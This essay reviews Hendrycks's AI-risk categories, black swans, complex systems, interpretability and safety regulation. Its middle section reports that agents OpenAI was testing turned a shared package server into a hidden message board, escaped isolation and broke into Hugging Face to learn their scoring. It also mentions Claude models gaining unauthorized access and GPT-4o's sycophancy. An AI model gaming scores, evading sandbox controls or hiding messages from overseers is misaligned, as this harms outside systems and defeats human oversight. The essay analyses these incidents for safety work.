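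Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such blind spots by checking seven AI safety techniques against seven general ways they could fail. One is a jump in AI abilities beyond the level at which a technique works. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable differences. They recommend that researchers often favor a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising additions because these methods work so differently from the seven techniques.

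Layers of defense are especially likely to share a blind spot for unknown unknowns. If one team designs every layer from the same list of dangers, a danger missing from the list may well get past all of them. Layers designed by people with different assumptions should catch more of these dangers, which is a practical reason for the HRO habit of hiring people with varied backgrounds.

A few pages after the 90% figure, Hendrycks himself writes that safety engineers largely consider the Swiss cheese model and similar methods "overly simplistic and outdated", because they treat accidents as neat chains of events. Extra safeguards also make a system more complex. For instance, operators with several monitoring systems may get contradictory instructions and not know which to follow. The 90% figure is therefore best treated as an optimistic rule of thumb.

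### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what its models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes, or sealed environments, to keep them away from the internet and one another, but they could still download software packages through a shared server running a program called Artifactory.

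According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside evaluators, about 1,200 agents turned this server into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that a flaw in the test had made impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, though OpenAI had not included any such check.

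The incident fits two of the four categories. It was a case of rogue AI, because the agents pursued a high score in ways they recognized were outside their assigned tasks. It was also an organizational accident, because a test was faulty and a server let supposedly isolated agents communicate. It was not malicious use, since no person intended the attack. Competition may have encouraged OpenAI to hurry, but neither METR's findings nor OpenAI's account establishes this.

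Someone who had read the overview in 2023 would have known about some elements of the Hugging Face attack. The overview describes AI systems that exploit loopholes in their goals, and it warns that groups of interacting agents could develop goals nobody anticipated. But nothing in its categories would have led that reader to inspect a package server. The attack surprised even Ajeya Cotra, a specialist who helped investigate it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had wrong at the start of the investigation. For instance, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. One expert's surprise is limited evidence, but Cotra held these assumptions even after OpenAI had announced the incident.

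OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination looks less rare in OpenAI's own timeline. On May 8, an agent whose task was accidentally impossible tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note asking others for a file it could not find. By late May, agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

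More warnings came that summer. After an alarm on June 27, responders found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The server failed a week later, and OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. The company blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The next day, agents started a new message board by hiding messages in folder names. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

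By the end of June, some OpenAI employees had seen the message board, so it was no longer an unknown unknown to the whole company. But according to OpenAI, its significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. The habits of HROs are meant to prevent this kind of failure, and here they would probably have helped more than the four categories. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, though warnings look clearer in hindsight and on-call staff have to judge alarms quickly.

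The repairs of early July also show the limits of fixing only known problems. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and the agents found others. The overview includes a fictional story in which a company reacts similarly to a near miss. It blocks the kind of help a hacker got from its model but makes no fundamental changes. Terrorists later use a more capable model from the company to break into government systems and steal nuclear and biological secrets.

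OpenAI had several layers of defense, but two of them, the barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet, depended on the same Artifactory server. Weaknesses in Artifactory let the agents get around both. OpenAI now calls for overlapping controls that are independent of one another. It also says that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the behavior, but those were not running during the test. A staged release would not have helped, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. This account of the safeguards comes from OpenAI, and METR's investigation did not cover how effective they were.

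METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would bring the study of near misses to AI, where METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies.

### A strategy for governments

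*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a later plan for governments, has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under deterrence, a country that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and competitiveness is meant to make a country stronger. Of the 2023 categories, the plan mostly addresses the AI race and malicious use, and organizational risk is not one of its main headings.

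The change may reflect the audience. CAIS's summary, the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, presents the plan as a national security strategy, and governments have more practice at deterring rivals than at improving a laboratory's habits. But accidents matter for deterrence too. Hugging Face had known about the intruder for days before anyone traced the attack to a test that had gone wrong. If the agents had broken into another country's data center instead, its government might have spent those days deciding whether to retaliate.

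## Rare and unforeseen events in the 2024 textbook

In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks lists dangers and also plans for ones he has not listed. The first chapter keeps the four risk categories of the 2023 overview and maps them onto later chapters: malicious use onto governance, the AI race onto collective action problems, organizational risks onto safety engineering, and rogue AIs onto the safety of individual systems. He returns to the argument about natural selection in the chapter on collective action. He warns that the mapping is imperfect and that the book is not a definitive guide to all AI risks, because research on them is too new and moves too fast.

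Hendrycks discusses unknown unknowns by name in the safety engineering chapter, although an unforeseen danger could come from any of the four categories. His main example is the turkey that Nassim Nicholas Taleb made famous in *The Black Swan*. People feed the turkey and protect it from predators, so each day gives it more reason to believe they mean well. Then they take it to the slaughterhouse. The turkey's belief fit all of its evidence, and another month of the same evidence would only have made it more confident.

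### Averages, sums and a lottery

Some quantities have thin tails, meaning that extreme values do not occur. Nobody is 100 meters tall, so no one person can change the average height of a large group by much. Other quantities have long tails, meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total. Hendrycks writes that the top 1% of artists earn about 77% of the revenue in the music industry.

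An average is misleading if the extreme cases have not happened yet. In one of Hendrycks's graphs, most events have an impact below 10, with a mean of about 4 and a median of 3. Adding one event with an impact of 10,000 raises the mean to about 14, but the median event still has an impact of 3.

Analysts often calculate the risk of a whole system with a sum:

Risk = Σ P(hazard) × severity(hazard)

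The sum covers only the hazards on the analyst's list. Suppose, in an invented example, that an industry's listed hazards add up to 12 expected deaths a year. An unlisted hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people would add 100. By leaving it out, the analyst in effect gives it a probability of zero. Even if every estimate on the list is correct, the total is only a minimum. Hendrycks suggests that analysts can try to add a rough allowance for black swans, but this makes the result far less certain.

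A calculation can also go wrong when every hazard is on the list. Hendrycks imagines a lottery that usually pays $15 but occasionally costs the player $10,000. If the chance of losing is 0.1%, the expected result is

0.999 × 15 − 0.001 × 10,000 = +$4.985

If the chance is 0.3%, it is

0.997 × 15 − 0.003 × 10,000 = −$15.045

The player breaks even when the chance of losing, p, satisfies

15 × (1 − p) = 10,000 × p, so p = 15 / 10,015 ≈ 0.15%

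A player who estimates the chance at 0.1% therefore has little room for error, and experience doesn't help much. A run of 500 wins puts the player $7,500 ahead, but it is weak evidence that the lottery is worth playing, because such a run has a 61% chance at the better odds and a 22% chance at the worse ones.

This lottery is a known unknown, because the player knows that a large loss is possible. Someone who did not know about the loss would leave out the second term and value each ticket at $15.

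Hendrycks concludes that cost-benefit analysis is unsuitable when the probabilities are this uncertain, and that people should consider the extremes as well as the average. For example, a river with an average depth of four feet may be eight feet deep in the middle. His conclusion goes a little too far, because the calculation still shows that the decision depends on the 0.15% figure, although it can do this only for a loss that somebody has thought to include.

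### Waiting for evidence

People who lack information often prefer to wait for more. This is sensible when the tails are thin, because each observation improves the estimate and no single event can do extreme damage. When the tails are long, most new observations are of ordinary events and reveal little about rare ones. People may then learn of a danger too late to act on it, and Hendrycks calls waiting in these circumstances the delay fallacy. Governments that put off preparing for a pandemic seemed to be right for years, and then had to compete for scarce protective equipment when COVID-19 arrived.

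He also warns against treating an absence of evidence of danger as proof of safety. The absence is evidence of safety only if the danger would probably have appeared by now, and a new technology may not have existed for long enough. METR (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the kinds of evidence it uses to assess AI agents, which is reasonable as long as somebody has looked where the evidence would be likely to appear.

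Anthropic's search for its own incidents illustrates the difficulty. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The second result is much stronger evidence, partly because the scan also found all four known incidents. But the scan looked for signs of internet access, so it might have missed harmful behavior that left no such signs.

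The same problem affects broader claims about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think the company's models have no severe hidden misalignment (goals or behavior that conflict with what their developers intend). This is much like the turkey's reasoning, but Anthropic also has other evidence, including tests of the models themselves, and it acknowledges that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

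Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

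If models are safe because they are weak, their safety record is poor evidence that stronger successors will be safe. Hendrycks points out that a system might not try to deceive anyone until it is capable enough to succeed.

His argument also has a limit, because an absence of evidence does not show that a danger exists. Paraphrasing the policy expert Richard Danzig, Hendrycks writes that nobody should need evidence that a gun is loaded before refusing to play Russian roulette. But everyone already knows what a loaded gun can do, so Hendrycks needs independent reasons for suspicion to apply the comparison to AI. He offers three: AI systems are new, they are complex, and society may connect them so closely that one mistake leads to many others.

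### Surprising to most people, or to everyone

Hendrycks defines a black swan as "a tail event that was largely unpredictable to most people before it happened." He deliberately avoids a stricter definition that would include only events nobody could have predicted. COVID-19 therefore counts, although epidemiologists had warned governments for years, and so does the 2008 financial crisis, which a few experts predicted.

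Elsewhere he seems to use the stricter meaning. He writes that people cannot prepare specific defenses against black swans because they cannot predict what form these will take, and the book's website describes them as "essentially unpredictable unknowns." The shortage of protective equipment does not fit this description. Experts who understood the danger had recommended this specific defense, but many governments had not bought enough of it.

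Under the loose definition, publishing a list of risks can turn some black swans into known unknowns. One of Hendrycks's examples is a flash war, in which automated weapons escalate a conflict before people can intervene. If enough officials read about flash wars, one would no longer surprise most of them. The four categories are therefore part of his response to black swans. They don't help with dangers nobody has imagined, which he accepts may exist.

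Most of his remedies also work by adding dangers to the list. To expand their "safety imagination," people play a game of "what if" and question their own assumptions. This can uncover a danger that nobody had considered, but the participants can still share a blind spot. Horizon scanning, which means watching for future threats, works best for dangers that some specialist already suspects or that have shown early signs. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could help by running detailed simulations, which might produce events their designers did not expect, though the designers still have to decide what to simulate.

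A red team finds weaknesses and then challenges the organization to explain how it would respond. It may well discover new attacks, but it is less likely to notice harms that involve no attacker.

"Planning to plan" means deciding in advance who will meet in an emergency and how they will choose a response, much like the general response plans in the 2023 overview. It can be done without identifying the danger beforehand, but it works only if people notice the danger and have time to meet. In a flash war, they would not have time. Hendrycks therefore also recommends limiting the damage in advance, for example by giving AI systems only the access they need for their tasks and by releasing new technology slowly.

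All of these measures can look unnecessary when they succeed. If a government prepares for a disaster and none occurs, some people will conclude that it wasted its money. Hendrycks calls this the preparedness paradox. The measures are also hard to evaluate, because years can pass without a disaster whether or not they work.

### Why complex systems surprise people

In the next chapter, Hendrycks attributes many of these surprises to complex systems, whose behavior can change abruptly as they grow. A hundred army ants will walk in circles until they die, but tens of thousands behave like a single intelligent organism. Similarly, as developers made large language models bigger, the models gained abilities they were not specifically trained for, such as three-digit arithmetic. A safe small AI system may therefore become unsafe when developers scale it up.

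Feedback makes prediction harder still. Hendrycks uses an equation for the size of an animal population:

xₙ₊₁ = r × xₙ × (1 − xₙ)

Here xₙ is the population in generation n, as a share of the maximum its environment can support, and r is its growth rate. If two populations start at 40.0% and 40.1% and r is 3.2, they soon settle into the same repeating cycle. If r is 3.8, one is at about 33% and the other at about 82% after twelve generations. The rule is simple and fully known, yet a tiny error in measuring the starting population ruins the forecast. People who work with real complex systems face this sensitivity without knowing all the rules.

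Attempts to fix such systems can backfire. In 1989 Mexico City tried to reduce pollution by allowing each car on the road only on certain days. Emissions fell at first, but then rose above their old level because people bought second cars, which were often older and dirtier. In 2012 a government department in Northern Ireland offered businesses a wood pellet subsidy slightly higher than the pellets' cost, and some businesses reportedly heated empty buildings for profit.

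Hendrycks suggests that complex systems often have stable states to which they return after a disturbance. He admits that his explanations of particular failures are largely speculative. He advises changing the conditions that create the stable state, as the Netherlands did when it built cycle paths instead of only restricting cars. For AI, that again means reducing competitive pressure and improving research culture. But these are also interventions in a complex system and could have side effects.

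The two chapters are in some tension. Hendrycks argues that theory alone cannot reveal every danger, so making AI safe will require trial and error, just as medicine requires clinical trials. But he also writes that society must not let certain disasters happen even once. His partial solution is to start with small systems and scale them up cautiously. This should help with dangers that first appear in a mild form, but he accepts that a larger system may have entirely new properties.

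### Looking inside the models

Researchers might avoid some of this trial and error if they could see what a model was doing internally. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behavior by finding out what its internal parts do. In principle, it could reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that AI models are too complex for mechanistic interpretability to work well. An advanced model fills terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of the detail. It would lose the edge cases first, and those are often where the risks are.

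The AI Frontiers essay also reviews more than a decade of disappointing results. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but these neurons performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Another technique, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to describe a model's activity using a small number of features. It did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

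Hendrycks is more cautious in the textbook, where he writes that complexity partly depends on how well people understand a system. Superconductivity seemed too complex to explain until physicists realized they could treat electrons as pairs. A similar discovery about AI models is at least possible.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, a method Hendrycks has worked on that reads and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons at once. They report that it has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. But their point about edge cases applies here too, because a short description of a broad pattern omits detail. Researchers also usually have to decide which property to look for, such as dishonesty, and they can't do that for an unknown unknown.

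In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, answers this kind of skepticism without mentioning Hendrycks. He points out that people built neural networks and can study them as closed, deterministic systems, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin and described the field as an attempt at a biology of AI. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, but he thinks partial understanding is still useful.

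Potts also concedes that interpretability has not yet produced a clear success for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing its training and instructions. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs to search for weaknesses. But he would invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioral tests to fail eventually. That is a good reason to fund both approaches, even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about the results so far.

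### The case for naming dangers

A warning about unknown dangers always applies, because a company may have missed one however many it has dealt with. The warning does not help the company choose between two safeguards, and a regulator cannot easily punish anyone for ignoring it. Hendrycks wants people to have evidence of safety before they take extreme risks, but admits that such evidence may be impossible to find.

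Named threat models are much easier to use. One of Anthropic's is AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February argument about this danger and expected Anthropic to revise its public report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could identify such a precise disagreement because Anthropic had named the danger and set a threshold.

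Naming dangers also lets people compare them and notice changes. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At a July meeting of nearly 200 people from companies, universities and governments, a common theme was that safety requires reliable measurements and enforceable standards. The organizers' account, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), adds that current measurements fall well short.

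*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out voluntary rules that companies can follow to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Every company that signs must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also compile its own list of other risks from broader types, which include threats to public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being (ALLAI, 2025). Its model evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior.

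The code also sets a stopping point. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, companies must keep assessing and reducing risks until all the identified ones are acceptable. Regulators can enforce this requirement, but a company can meet it with a serious danger still missing from its list. Anthropic's August report states explicitly that "threat modeling is sufficient," a claim critics can at least challenge. Identifying a danger doesn't guarantee protection from it either. The same blog post describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had failed to notice.

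General precautions can have tests and stopping points too. A regulator could require a company to be able to shut down any AI system within a set time, whatever the reason, and check this with an unannounced drill. An auditor could look for AI agents with more access than their tasks require. A company could measure how long an alarm takes to reach someone with authority to act, which was a weakness at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. None of these checks requires anyone to predict the next danger. Deciding how much to spend on them is much harder, because that depends partly on how many dangers nobody has identified.
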